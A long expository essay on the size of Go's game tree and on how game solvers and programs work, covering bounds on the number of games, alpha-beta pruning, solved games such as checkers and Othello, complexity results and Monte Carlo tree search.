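The upper bound uses the graph of positions, in which a game never visits a position twice. Suppose that for every position we choose in advance which move to make if the game gets there. These choices fix a whole route through the graph. The number of ways to make them is the product of the numbers of possible moves over all positions, and Tromp and Farnebäck prove that there are no more games than that, even though a game can stop anywhere along its route. On the full board the average position has fewer than 361 possible moves, again counting both colours. Using the arithmetic mean is safe here, because it can only make an upper bound too high. The number of games is therefore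 at most

361^(2.08 × 10^170) ≈ 10^(5.3 × 10^170).

This upper bound is probably far too high. For a row of three points, the same formula gives a bound of 3^15 = 14,348,907 games, but there are only 907.

For the lower bound, Tromp and Farnebäck construct a family of extremely long games. They divide the board into a black area of 103 points, a white area of 103 points and 155 points that act as switches. Each area is connected, and every switch touches both areas. A game then goes as follows:

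1. Black fills the black area while White passes. From now on, a black stone on a switch means that it is on.
2. To turn a switch on, Black plays a stone there.
3. To turn one off, White first fills the white area and all switches that are off. This captures every black stone. The white stones on the switches now mark those that are off, so White turns another one off by playing there.
4. When it is time to turn a switch on again, Black fills the black area and all switches that are on, which captures every white stone.

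The 155 switches have 2^155 settings. A sequence called a Gray code runs through all of them, changing one switch at a time and never repeating a setting. This keeps the boards from repeating too, so superko allows the whole game. A player fills an area of 103 points about 2^154 times, and each time she can do it in 103! orders. That makes at least (103!)^(2^154) games, more than 10^(10^48).

Walraet found a way to make the games much longer. While one side of the board holds a pattern of stones that will never return later, the players can do what they like on the other side without repeating an earlier position. He runs a smaller version of the scheme inside each half, and a still smaller one inside that. He also lets the patterns contain stones of both colours, which makes many more patterns possible. This gives a game of about 10^105 moves and a lower bound of 10^(10^104.77) on the number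 of games. Walraet and Tromp (2016) state the bound as 10^(10^100), or a googolplex.

In the discussion with Jasiek, Tromp said that we will never know the exact number of games, because its digits would not fit in the universe. Knuth's method doesn't help either, because a player has at most 362 options per turn, including a pass, so a random walk would have to last about 4 × 10^99 turns before its estimate could reach a googolplex.

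These constructions have nothing to do with good play. One player fills half the board while the other passes, then loses all of those stones, and the opponent then does the same. Games this long make up almost the entire count. If a tournament ended every game after 1,000 turns, the number of possible games would drop from more than a googolplex to less than 10^2560. The limit would hardly affect players, since the longest game in the collection of 50,000 professional games has 411 moves.

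### Checking a number about Go

Jasiek's post appeared three days after the AlphaGo paper. He complained that Go players and journalists were repeating numbers without understanding them. His worst example was a popular science journal that gave 10^170, the number of positions, as the number of games. He had also often seen 10^761 quoted and suspected it was a misprint for 10^361.

He is right to complain about mixing up positions and games, but 250^450, his replacement for the AlphaGo paper's figure, is less convincing. A position with 250 empty points has 111 stones on it, and in a game of 450 moves the board is much fuller than that most of the time. The figure is also far too small as an estimate of the number of all legal games.

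Four questions help with any such figure:

1. What does it count? It may be positions, complete games or the leaves of a search tree.
2. Which rules does it assume? Without superko, the number of games is infinite. Some rule sets use situational superko, which bars a repeated board only if the same player is to move. A game can then visit a board twice, once for each player, so there are more games than under positional superko.
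3. Is it exact, a proven bound or an estimate? The lower and upper bounds on the number of games are both certain, but they are extremely far apart.
4. How does the exponent change with the assumptions? If ten more moves per game add 24 to the exponent, the last digits of the exponent mean very little.

| Figure | What it counts | Rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08 × 10^170 | Positions on the full board | Every string has a liberty | Exact |
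| 10^360 | Leaves of a full-width search tree | None specified; 250 choices on each of 150 moves | Rough estimate |
| 386,356,909,593 | Games on the two-by-two board | Positional superko, suicide allowed | Exact |
| 10^(10^100) | Games on the full board | Superko | Lower bound |
| 10^(10^171) | Games on the full board | Positional superko, suicide allowed | Upper bound |

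## How much of the tree a solver needs, and how Go compares with other games

Go's full-width tree has an estimated 10^360 leaves. A solver can find the result of perfect play without searching all of that tree. It can leave most of the tree out of its proof and avoid searching the same position twice, without risking a wrong answer.

### What a proof has to contain

In the first section, we used four lines of play to find that perfect play on a two-point board ends in a tie. To prove that Black can get at least a tie by passing, we need to check both of White's replies to the pass. To prove that Black can't do better, we need one good reply to each of Black's moves. White captures if Black plays a stone and passes if Black passes. Neither proof uses the line in which Black plays a stone and White fails to capture it, so we don't need its value.

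Each of these proofs is a solution tree. A solution tree for Black has one move wherever Black is to move and every legal move wherever White is to move. Only half of the turns branch, so if a game has b legal moves per turn and lasts d turns, the solution tree has about b^(d/2) leaves, which is the square root of the b^d leaves in the full tree.

### Alpha-beta pruning

The good moves aren't known in advance, so a program has to find the solution trees while it searches. The standard method is alpha-beta pruning. In this example, Black has three moves, White has three replies to each, and the numbers are Black's winning margins.

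```
Black plays A:   White's replies lead to  5  6  7
Black plays B:   White's replies lead to  3  6  8
Black plays C:   White's replies lead to  4  7  9
```

The program first examines all three replies to A. White would choose the lowest number, so A is worth 5. The first reply to B leads to 3, so White can hold Black to 3 or less after B, whatever the other two replies are worth. Black can already get 5 with A, so the program drops B. It also drops C after the first reply, which leads to 4, because that is less than 5. It examines five of the nine leaves and gets the same answer as full minimax.

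In a deeper tree, the program does this for both players. It keeps two bounds, alpha and beta. Alpha is the score Black can already be sure of, and beta is the score White can already limit Black to. The program stops searching a position as soon as the position's value can no longer lie between the two, which programmers call a cutoff.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. Suppose it tries B first, then C, then A, and reads each row from right to left. It needs all three replies to find that B is worth 3. The replies to C lead to 9, 7 and 4, all better for Black than 3, so it has to examine all of them. The same happens with A, so the program examines all nine leaves.

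With the best order, the number of leaves is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. The two powers are the sizes of the two solution trees, one for each player, and the trees share one leaf. In the example this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published the formula in 1975. As Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) explain in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, it is a lower bound for every algorithm that finds the minimax value of a uniform tree, so no cleverer search could do better on such a tree.

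Searching one ply deeper doesn't always multiply the work by the same factor. With 35 moves per position, as in chess, the formula gives 69 leaves at depth two, 1,259 at depth three and 2,449 at depth four. The third ply multiplies the work by about 18, and the fourth by about two.

Trying moves in the best order requires knowing the best moves, which the search is meant to find. Programs therefore estimate the order by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, each time first trying the move that came out best in the previous round. A wrong guess slows the search but never changes the result. Plaat and colleagues tested this method with strong programs for checkers, Othello and chess. When a cutoff occurred at a position the program had searched deeply, the first move tried caused it more than 90% of the time. Near the leaves, the rate was about 90% for two of the programs and 75% for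 the Othello program.

In real games, a search can do better than the formula because some branches are smaller than others. If two moves would both cause a cutoff, a program saves work by searching the one with the smaller tree below it. In chess, that move may begin a series of checks, since a player in check has few legal moves.

### The square root of 10^360

With 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, perfect alpha-beta pruning leaves

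250^75 + 250^75 − 1 ≈ 1.4 × 10^180

leaves. That is 10^180 times fewer than before, but still far too many. If all the matter in the universe had performed 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, and each had examined one leaf, the search would have covered one leaf in 10^60. With Tromp's estimate of 10^831 for the full tree, the square root is about 10^415.

Pruning helps much more when the search stops early. In Go, a search of about 10^12 leaves reaches five plies without pruning and almost ten with perfect pruning. In chess, the corresponding depths are about eight and sixteen plies.

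The pruned tree has almost seven billion leaves for every legal position of Go, so a search of it would reach the same positions again and again.

### Merging repeated positions

Chess players call it a transposition when different orders of moves lead to the same position. Programs store the position values they have found in a transposition table. Plaat and colleagues compared the smallest alpha-beta trees with and without such a table. The table shrank the tree by a factor of four for chess at a depth of nine plies and by a factor of nine for checkers at fifteen plies. The reduction was smaller for Othello, where a move can turn over many discs, so the same moves in a different order often lead to a different board.

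Symmetric positions can share an entry in the table. Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, give the example of qubic. Its grid has 192 symmetries, and they reduce the 249,984 ways to play the first three moves to seven.

In Go, superko makes it risky to reuse stored results, because a position's value can depend on the earlier boards. It is safe to reuse a result only if all the earlier boards are the same too, which almost never happens. The Go solver MIGOS took 3.3 seconds to solve the four-by-four board with the basic ko rule and 1.1 hours with a form of superko.

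Kharma and Schintke found a way to reuse many more results in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026). Suppose a program has proved that Black wins from some position, and it then reaches the same position through a different sequence of moves. If one of Black's moves in the proof would repeat a board from the new sequence, that move is illegal and the proof fails. If one of White's moves would repeat a board, White has one fewer option and Black still wins. The program therefore only has to compare the boards in the new sequence with those that the winner's moves create in the proof.

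The proof must also not rely on superko having barred one of White's moves, since that move might be legal in the new game. And Black must not have lost any stones on points that the proof counts as safe territory, because recapturing there could repeat an earlier board position. With these rules, the search was about 6,000 times smaller than one that reused proofs only for identical histories.

### How checkers and Othello were solved

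Game researchers distinguish three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the opening position. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this result against any opponent. A strong solution gives perfect play from every legal position.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play ends in a draw. They had begun in 1989, and worked both forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

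They worked backwards from the end of the game, first determining the result of every position with one piece, then using these results for the positions with two pieces, and so on up to ten. This gave them a database of 3.9 × 10^13 positions, which they compressed into 237 gigabytes. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the number of pieces soon falls to ten and a search can stop there.

They searched forwards from the opening. One program kept track of the unfinished proof and chose which positions to work on next using proof-number search, which estimates how many positions still have to be solved to complete each part of a proof and always continues where the fewest remain. Other programs tried to solve the chosen positions. They first ran Chinook, the team's checkers player, usually for 15 seconds. If Chinook had not found a proof, they ran a second solver for 100 seconds.

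The stored part of the proof has about 10^7 positions, and each represents a search of about 10^7 more. The forward search therefore examined about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of the game's positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that without the databases, alpha-beta pruning would have had to search about 10^21 positions even with optimistic assumptions, ten million times as many.

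Othello is larger, with an estimated 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw. The board has 64 squares, and the game starts with 60 of them empty. Takizawa proceeded as follows:

1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating symmetric ones as the same and leaving out those without a legal move. The Othello program Edax evaluated each for ten seconds.
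2. He selected 2,587 of them and predicted their results. If all of these predictions were right, the opening position had to be a draw.
3. He proved the predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

Solving Othello took 1.5 × 10^18 position searches, or about one for every seven billion positions in the game. This is far below 10^29, the square root of the tree estimate. The square root applies to a uniform tree without transpositions, but Othello's tree is not uniform and has transpositions.

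Both solutions are weak, so if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored strategy still guarantees a draw but may miss the win. Takizawa's *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024) defines a level between weak and strong, at which a program also takes the best possible advantage of every opponent's mistake in the games it plays. In a uniform tree with ideal move order, this takes at most about d times the work of a weak solution, where d is the length of the game. Searching the full tree for a strong solution takes b^d steps, where b is the number of moves available at each turn. That is the square of the work for a weak solution.

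### Solved boards of Go

The largest square Go board with a published solution is five by five. Erik van der Werf and his colleagues solved it in 2003 with MIGOS and showed that Black can take the whole board. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009), van der Werf and Winands extended the solutions to most boards with up to 30 intersections and found large errors in the human analysis of these boards. The table gives Black's winning margin in points.

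| Board | Earlier human analysis | Computer, basic ko | Computer, superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 × 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 × 7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5 × 6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |

On the three-by-seven board, MIGOS found a win by five points at a depth of 23 plies, matching the human analysts' result. The result stayed the same until the search reached 39 plies, when MIGOS found that Black can capture everything. The search can go deeper than the board's 21 points because captures make room for more moves. A result can therefore stay the same over many plies of searching and still be wrong.

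The superko values come from Kharma and Schintke. To prove a value such as 12, their solver, Sanko, shows that Black wins with a komi of 11.5 and that White wins with 12.5. Each proof is a solution tree for one of the players. On the four-by-seven board, superko bars a move that Black needs in the best line under basic ko, so Black's result is 16 points worse.

They also found a position on a row of twelve points where Black wins only by filling one of her own eyes. An eye is an empty point inside a player's own group, and filling it normally helps to kill the group. White captures three stones on the next move, but the sacrifice changes which boards can occur later, and Black needs that change to win. A program that leaves out such moves because they look obviously bad may fail to prove that Black wins.

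Sanko solves the five-by-five board under superko in 16 minutes with six threads, while the previous best program took 5.25 hours. Kharma and Schintke also solved eleven boards that nobody had solved under any rules, but none has more than 30 points.

Van der Werf and Winands predicted in 2009 that solvers like theirs should be able to solve six-by-six Go within five years. Müller still listed that board as a challenge in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* in 2023, and according to his *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki*, his group at the University of Alberta was working on it in 2024.

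Searches of small Go boards have covered a much larger share of the positions than searches of checkers or Othello. MIGOS examined 20 million positions to solve the four-by-five board, about one in 90 of the legal positions; 603 million to solve the five-by-five board, about one in 690; and 214 billion to show that Black wins by at least four points on the five-by-six board, about one in 440. Three boards are too few to establish a trend, but a solver for the full board that could skip all but one position in a billion would still have to examine 10^161 of them.

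Strong players have a much easier task than solvers. As Müller points out, a player can ignore unlikely moves on both sides, but a proof has to answer every legal move of the losing side, however bad. A neural network that suggests good moves therefore helps a solver only with the winning side's moves.

Some researchers train networks specifically for proofs. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes work on Killall-Go, a variant in which White wins by making a single safe group. Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style network to predict how large a proof will be instead of who will win. The solver then starts with the proofs predicted to be smallest. Experts believe White wins Killall-Go on the seven-by-seven board, but the 2025 paper still treats this as unproven.

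### Sizes, solutions and playing strength

The table below compares Go with other games. The tree estimate for tic-tac-toe is Allis's. The one for nine-by-nine Go is very rough, because it assumes 50 moves per game and 55 choices per move. The other tree estimates and the position count for shogi are in a table by Hsu (2013), in *Games solved*.

| Game | Positions | Tree estimate (b^d) | Solved? | Machines passed the best humans |
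|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 3.6 × 10^5 | Strongly: draw | Never, since people can play perfectly |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 10^21 | Strongly: first player wins | 1988, with the first solution |
| Checkers | 5.0 × 10^20 | 10^31 | Weakly, 2007: draw | By 1996 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 10^58 | Weakly, 2023: draw | 1997 |
| Go, 9 × 9 | 1.04 × 10^38 | 10^87 | No | No clear date, after 2009 |
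| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 10^123 | No | Between 1997 and 2007 |
| Shogi | about 10^71 | 10^226 | No | About 2017 |
| Go, 19 × 19 | 2.08 × 10^170 | 10^360 | No | 2016–2017 |

The last column is less exact than the others because one match doesn't settle who is stronger. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but in *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Schaeffer considered chess programs only comparable to the champion. By 2007, he and his colleagues counted the chess program Deep Fritz as superhuman. In shogi, the program Ponanza beat the holder of the Meijin title, one of the game's highest, in 2017. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

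Machines became stronger than people at checkers and Othello long before anyone solved these games. The gap was at least 11 years for checkers and 26 for Othello. Chess, shogi and Go remain unsolved, but people can no longer beat the best programs under normal conditions. A program therefore doesn't have to search a whole solution tree to beat every human player.

Programs did tend to master larger games later, but nine-by-nine Go is an important exception. It has fewer positions than chess and a smaller estimated tree. Yet in 2009, when chess programs were already superhuman, van der Werf and Winands described the best nine-by-nine programs only as challenging opponents for professionals, so the size of the game can't explain the delay. Chess programs could estimate fairly well who was ahead by counting pieces, and Go had no method as simple.

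### Large games with small solutions

A game's size is also a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. Go-moku, or five in a row on a 15-by-15 board, has about 10^105 positions, 10^60 times as many as chess. Allis and two colleagues still solved it in the 1990s. According to Heule and Rothkrantz, the solution covers only 138,790 positions.

This works because of threats. If Black has four stones in a row and can complete five on the next move, White has to block, because the other 200 or so legal moves all lose immediately. Black can win with a chain of such threats, and the solution tree hardly branches as long as the chain lasts.

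Awari, an African game about sowing and capturing seeds, is the opposite case. It has about 10^12 positions, and qubic has about 10^30. Oren Patashnik solved qubic in 1980 with a solution of 2,929 positions. John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari only in 2002, by computing all 889 billion positions. (Theirs is a strong solution, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.)

In a survey of solved games, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that decision complexity matters more than the number of positions. Go-moku and qubic fit this conclusion. However, researchers define decision complexity in different ways. Hsu uses it as another name for game-tree complexity, Schaeffer and colleagues use it to mean the difficulty of choosing correct moves, and Heule and Rothkrantz use it to mean the number of decisions that a stored solution needs.

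We can estimate decision complexity in advance under Hsu's definition, but the estimate is often misleading about difficulty. The estimate for go-moku (10^70) is larger than for Othello (10^58), yet solving Othello took almost 30 years longer and vastly more computing. Decision complexity as Heule and Rothkrantz define it is strongly linked to difficulty, but the link is nearly circular because we only learn the size of a solution by finding one.

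Heule and Rothkrantz argue instead that a game's solvability depends on which solving methods apply to it. Threat search works for go-moku, and endgame databases work for checkers because pieces leave the board. The applicable methods explain past results better than size does. But they admit that finding out which methods apply takes time and effort, so their approach doesn't make it easy to predict which game will be solved next either.

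The number of positions does limit which games can be solved by computing every position. In 1994, researchers could handle about 10^11 positions this way, and Hsu put the limit at about 10^13 for the years after 2007. Geoffrey Irving later used a supercomputer to solve pentago, which has 3 × 10^15 positions. This approach is hopeless for Go, which has 10^170 positions.

### Who wins Hex

We can find the winner of Hex without searching. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the left and right edges, and the other tries to connect the top and bottom. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so one player has to win.

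In 1949, the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player has a winning strategy in Hex on a board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it and follow that strategy herself. If the strategy called for the cell where the extra stone already stands, she could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she would win. But both players can't win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have one.

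The proof is the same length whether the board has 9 cells or a million. It is only an ultra-weak solution because it doesn't identify any good moves. Finding the strategies takes a search, which gets harder as the board grows. Müller reports that researchers had solved every opening move on the nine-by-nine board by 2012, but only the centre opening on the ten-by-ten board by 2013.

A similar argument shows that, in Go without komi, perfect play on the full board gives Black at least a tie. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass on the first move and use it with the colours swapped. If White also passed, the game would end in a tie, so White would not have won. The argument fails with komi, because two opening passes would then give White the win. Whether Black or White wins under perfect play with a komi of 7.5 is unknown.

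### Games with hidden cards and pieces

In poker, the players can't see each other's cards, so a position has no value on its own. Suppose a player bets only when she has strong cards. Her opponent will notice and fold, so she wins little with her strong cards. The value of betting with strong cards depends on how often she also bets with weak ones. Backward induction doesn't work here because it works out the value of each position separately.

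A solution instead gives the probability of each choice at every decision point. A decision point combines all situations that look the same to the player whose turn it is. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker. It has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, less than a millionth of the number of positions in checkers. Their algorithm improved its strategy over 1,579 rounds, which took 900 years of processor time. Müller explains that the solution is not exact, but that a lifetime of play would be too short to show a statistically significant difference from an exact one.

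Stratego has much more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the game, and there are about 1.4 × 10^33 possible arrangements. The usual estimate of 10^115 positions counts the board as a referee would see it. A player sees only her own half of that information, so she has to choose a move that works well against many possible arrangements. Comparing 10^115 with Go's 10^170 positions is therefore a poor way to judge which game is harder.

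### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theorists study how the work of finding the winner grows with the size of the board. They consider the hardest positions on boards of n by n points. They don't study a single board size, because a finite table could hold all the answers for it, even if nobody could ever compute that table.

In 1980, David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved that Go is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input size n, such as n² or n³. A typical problem in this class is deciding who can win a game in which two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and the first player wins if a logical formula comes out true. The first player can win "x or y" by making x true, while the second player can win "x and y" by making y false. PSPACE-hardness means that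 we can quickly translate any such formula into a Go position that Black can win exactly when the first player can win the formula game.

Three years later, John Michael Robson proved that Go with the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Under this rule, repeated captures can make games exponentially long. Because Go with this rule is EXPTIME-complete, no algorithm can find the winner in polynomial time for all positions on all board sizes. Nobody has proved this from PSPACE-hardness alone.

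Superko may make the problem even harder, because the players must consider all earlier boards. Robson showed in 1984 that a ban on repetition has this effect in chess and checkers, but his method didn't work for Go. Bläser and Czerner made the first progress on this question in November 2026, with a result for positions that come with a compact description of the earlier boards. The positions in their proof can arise in legal play, unlike those in some earlier proofs of this kind.

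These results don't establish how hard a game is on a board of a particular size or from the opening position. Checkers is EXPTIME-complete and Othello is PSPACE-complete on boards of growing size, but researchers have solved both games on the standard board. Hex is PSPACE-complete, but Nash proved that the first player wins from an empty board of any size.

Complexity results also don't measure how hard it is to play well. In a ladder, for example, one player chases a string of stones diagonally across the board, leaving it with a single liberty after each move. Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp proved that deciding whether the string can escape is PSPACE-complete. But in real games, most ladders are simple zigzags, and beginners learn to read them in their first weeks.

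## Planning by evaluation and sampling before AlphaGo

Chess programs overtook the best human players without solving chess. They look a limited number of moves ahead, estimate who is winning in each position at the end of the search, and work backwards from these estimates as if they were final results. The estimates come from an evaluation function, which assigns a number to any position. Claude Shannon and Alan Turing both proposed this design in the early 1950s.

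An evaluation function reduces d in b^d. A program can also reduce b by ignoring moves that look bad. Without pruning, a search of six plies with 250 moves per position has about 2.4 × 10^14 leaves. If the program considers only ten moves per position, it can search fourteen plies with 10^14 leaves. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, neither shortcut is safe, because the evaluation can be wrong and the program may ignore the best move.

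### How Deep Blue judged a position

Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, describes Deep Blue's evaluation function as a weighted sum of features of the position. Chess programs typically start with the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. They then add smaller terms for features such as king safety. The published version of Deep Blue had 8,150 weights. Grandmasters advised IBM's engineers, who adjusted the weights by hand until the program played well enough.

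A count of pieces can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a protected pawn, White has gained one point but is about to lose nine. Chess programs therefore keep searching while captures are pending and evaluate only quiet positions. A few extra plies usually correct this error.

Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, examined about 500,000 positions per second, and Deep Blue examined hundreds of times as many. The speed mattered because experiments had linked deeper search to stronger play in chess (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001, *Computer Go*).

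Igami notes that a program with a perfect evaluation function would not need to search, since it could compare the positions after each legal move and pick the best. A program that could search to the end of the game would not need an evaluation function. Deep Blue had neither a perfect evaluation function nor a complete search, but its evaluation was good enough for a deep search to make up for many of its errors.

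### Why Go had no simple count

Who is ahead in Go depends on which stones will survive and how much territory they will surround. Stone counts are a poor guide because the players take turns, so they have about the same number of stones until someone captures a large group.

Bouzy and Cazenave start with the simplest evaluation function they can think of, which is close to area scoring. For each colour, it counts the stones and the empty points that have only neighbours of that colour, then subtracts White's total from Black's. This gives the right score only when the players have filled in the board enough that nobody can dispute any point. People stop much earlier, when they agree on who will control each area. The table shows roughly how many moves a game lasts in each case. The last column comes from a program that played itself using the simple count.

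| Board | People stop | The simple count is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 60 moves | 160 moves |
| 13 × 13 | 120 moves | 340 moves |
| 19 × 19 | 250 moves | 720 moves |

On the full board, a search would have to go about 720 plies deep before it could rely on the simple count. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering reaches almost ten plies with 10^12 leaves.

To evaluate a position earlier, a program has to predict which stones will live. Bouzy's program Indigo did it like this:

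1. It joined strings into a group if a local search showed that the opponent could not separate them.
2. It estimated the area around each group and counted the group's eyes. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.
3. It compared neighbouring weak groups to see which would capture the other.
4. If a group had too few eyes, too little room and no way to escape or win a fight, Indigo gave its points to the opponent. It then repeated the analysis, since one group's death can change the prospects of its neighbours.
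5. When it found no more dead groups, it added up the points.

Evaluating a single position therefore took many small searches, and one mistake about a large group could ruin the whole score.

Even a correct local analysis can fail, because a stone's worth may depend on stones far away. In a ladder, the chased string usually escapes if it connects to a friendly stone in its path, which may be in the opposite corner. A ladder across the full board takes more than 50 moves to play out, so a ten-ply search does not reach the end. Müller's *Counting the Score* gives another example, in which each of two corners on its own belongs safely to White. Black has a move between them that threatens both, and White can save only one.

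Many good moves have no immediate effect on the score. A defensive move against a hidden threat may seem to lose points, because its benefit appears only if the opponent attacks much later. Müller found that a program that counts only territory plays greedily and spreads its stones too thin. Many early programs chose moves by rules of thumb instead of evaluating the full board. In 2002, *The Way to Go* in the ICGA Journal stated that nobody had yet developed a reasonably good evaluation function for complex Go positions.

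These programs played poorly. A weaker Go player can receive a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start of the game. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that Go Intellect, the winner of the 1994 World Computer Go Championship, lost all three games against young players despite a 15-stone handicap. A few years later, Müller gave the program Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won. He could do this because he knew the program's weaknesses, and most people could not have done the same.

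### Was size the obstacle?

Bouzy and Cazenave compared the sizes of games with the strength of programs around 2000. For checkers, Othello, chess and full-board Go, the larger the game, the worse programs did against people. Nine-by-nine Go was an exception, because its best programs were far weaker than human players despite the small board. They concluded that the difficulty lay in the evaluation function.

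The comparison shows that a smaller game can be harder for programs at a given time, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to evaluation. Programmers having put less work into the small board could also explain the difference. Bouzy and Cazenave disagreed with that explanation, but they admitted that there were so few nine-by-nine competitions that it was hard to say which program was best. The small board had also never had a project like Deep Blue.

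Igami attributes the weakness of early shogi programs to the game's size, about 10^71 positions. In 2005, however, Kunihito Hoki wrote Bonanza, a program whose evaluation function had 50 million weights. He set them with statistical methods, using 50,000 professional games. Bonanza won the computer shogi world championship in 2006, and most later programs copied the method, which gave them a better evaluation function for a game of the same size.

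There is also a good case that size mattered. Search worked very well on Go problems that were small enough. Thomas Wolf's program Gotools solved life-and-death problems at the level of a very strong amateur (5-dan) and found an error in a published dictionary of such problems, but it could only handle enclosed areas with at most 13 empty points. If a computer could search to the end of a full game, it could evaluate moves just by counting the final score. Go is too big for that, so programs needed a good evaluation function, and for decades nobody could write one.

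### Random playouts

In 1993, Bernd Brügmann described a different kind of evaluation in *Monte Carlo Go*. His program Gobble played the game to the end many times, with largely random moves for both sides, and averaged the results of these playouts. Gobble's only Go knowledge was a rule against filling one's own eyes, without which the players would keep destroying their own safe groups.

A playout avoids the problem of judging an unfinished position because it ends with a full board, where the simple count is correct. It follows only one line of play, so even a long playout takes hundreds of steps instead of b^d.

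The accuracy of the average depends on the number of playouts and how much their results vary, but not on how many games are possible, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts, so halving it takes four times as many. If the scores vary by about 100 points, reducing the error to one point takes about 10,000 playouts.

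Playouts can also estimate the chance of winning instead of the expected score. Müller shows why this matters with the example of a player who can either attack a group or defend her own territory. She should defend if she is ahead, because that wins safely, and attack if she is behind, even if the attack will probably fail. A program that maximises its expected score cannot get both cases right.

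However, the average measures how good a position is if both sides play randomly. Suppose Black has a move that loses to one of White's 80 replies and wins against all the others. If White replies at random, Black's move succeeds in about 99% of playouts. A good player would always find the winning reply, but more playouts only bring the estimate closer to 99%.

On the nine-by-nine board, Gobble was about as strong as an average Go program, which Bouzy and Cazenave found amazing for something so simple. Coulom writes in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that other programmers did not take it seriously at first.

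### Monte Carlo tree search

The remedy is to let the results of earlier playouts guide the choice of moves in later ones. In 2006, Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a growing search tree in his program Crazy Stone. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describes how the values in the tree gradually change from averages to minimax values as the number of playouts increases. The same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced UCT, a simple rule for choosing moves inside the tree. In its usual form, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats four steps:

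1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that the rule prefers until it leaves the stored tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays a random playout from there to the end of the game.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the record of every move it chose inside the tree.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits or the best average.

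Selection resembles a gambler's problem with several slot machines whose odds she doesn't know. If she only plays the machine with the best results so far, she may miss a better one that had a few unlucky tries. If she tries all machines equally often, she wastes money on bad ones. UCT treats each position in the tree as a separate problem of this kind and chooses the move with the highest score:

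```
score = w/n + c × √(ln t / n)
```

Here n is the number of visits to the move, w is how many of those visits led to a win for the player to move, and t is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The first term is the win rate, and the second is a bonus for moves with few visits, scaled by the constant c. With c = √2 and machines whose odds never change, the probability that the true win rate exceeds the score is at most 1/t⁴.

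Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* gives an example with three moves and 30 playouts. With ten playouts each, the moves win 4, 3 and 9 times. If the program favours the better moves, it might instead split the playouts 9, 6 and 15. The table shows the scores for this case with c = 1.

| Move | Wins / visits | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 9 | 0.444 | 0.615 | 1.06 |
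| B | 2 / 6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.09 |
| C | 14 / 15 | 0.933 | 0.476 | 1.41 |

The next playout goes to C. B has a higher score than A despite its lower win rate, because it has had fewer visits. If C keeps winning at the same rate, it gets about 50 more playouts in a row before its bonus shrinks enough that B is chosen again.

As the best move gets a larger share of the visits, the average also approaches that move's value, which is what minimax would use. With ten playouts for each move, the player wins 16 out of 30, or 53%. With the visits in the table, she wins 20 out of 30, or 67%. After the 50 further playouts of C, the average is about 84%.

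The same thing happens on the opponent's turns. In the earlier example with 80 replies, the search eventually tries White's good reply, which does well for White. It then chooses that reply more and more often, so the success rate of Black's move drops from 99% towards zero.

### What the convergence proof is worth

Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of playouts grows. Unlike a slot machine's odds, a move's odds change during the search because the program keeps improving its choices further down the tree, and the proof has to account for this. Shah, Xie and Xu, in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), object that the proof relies on the results settling around their average faster than they are likely to in general.

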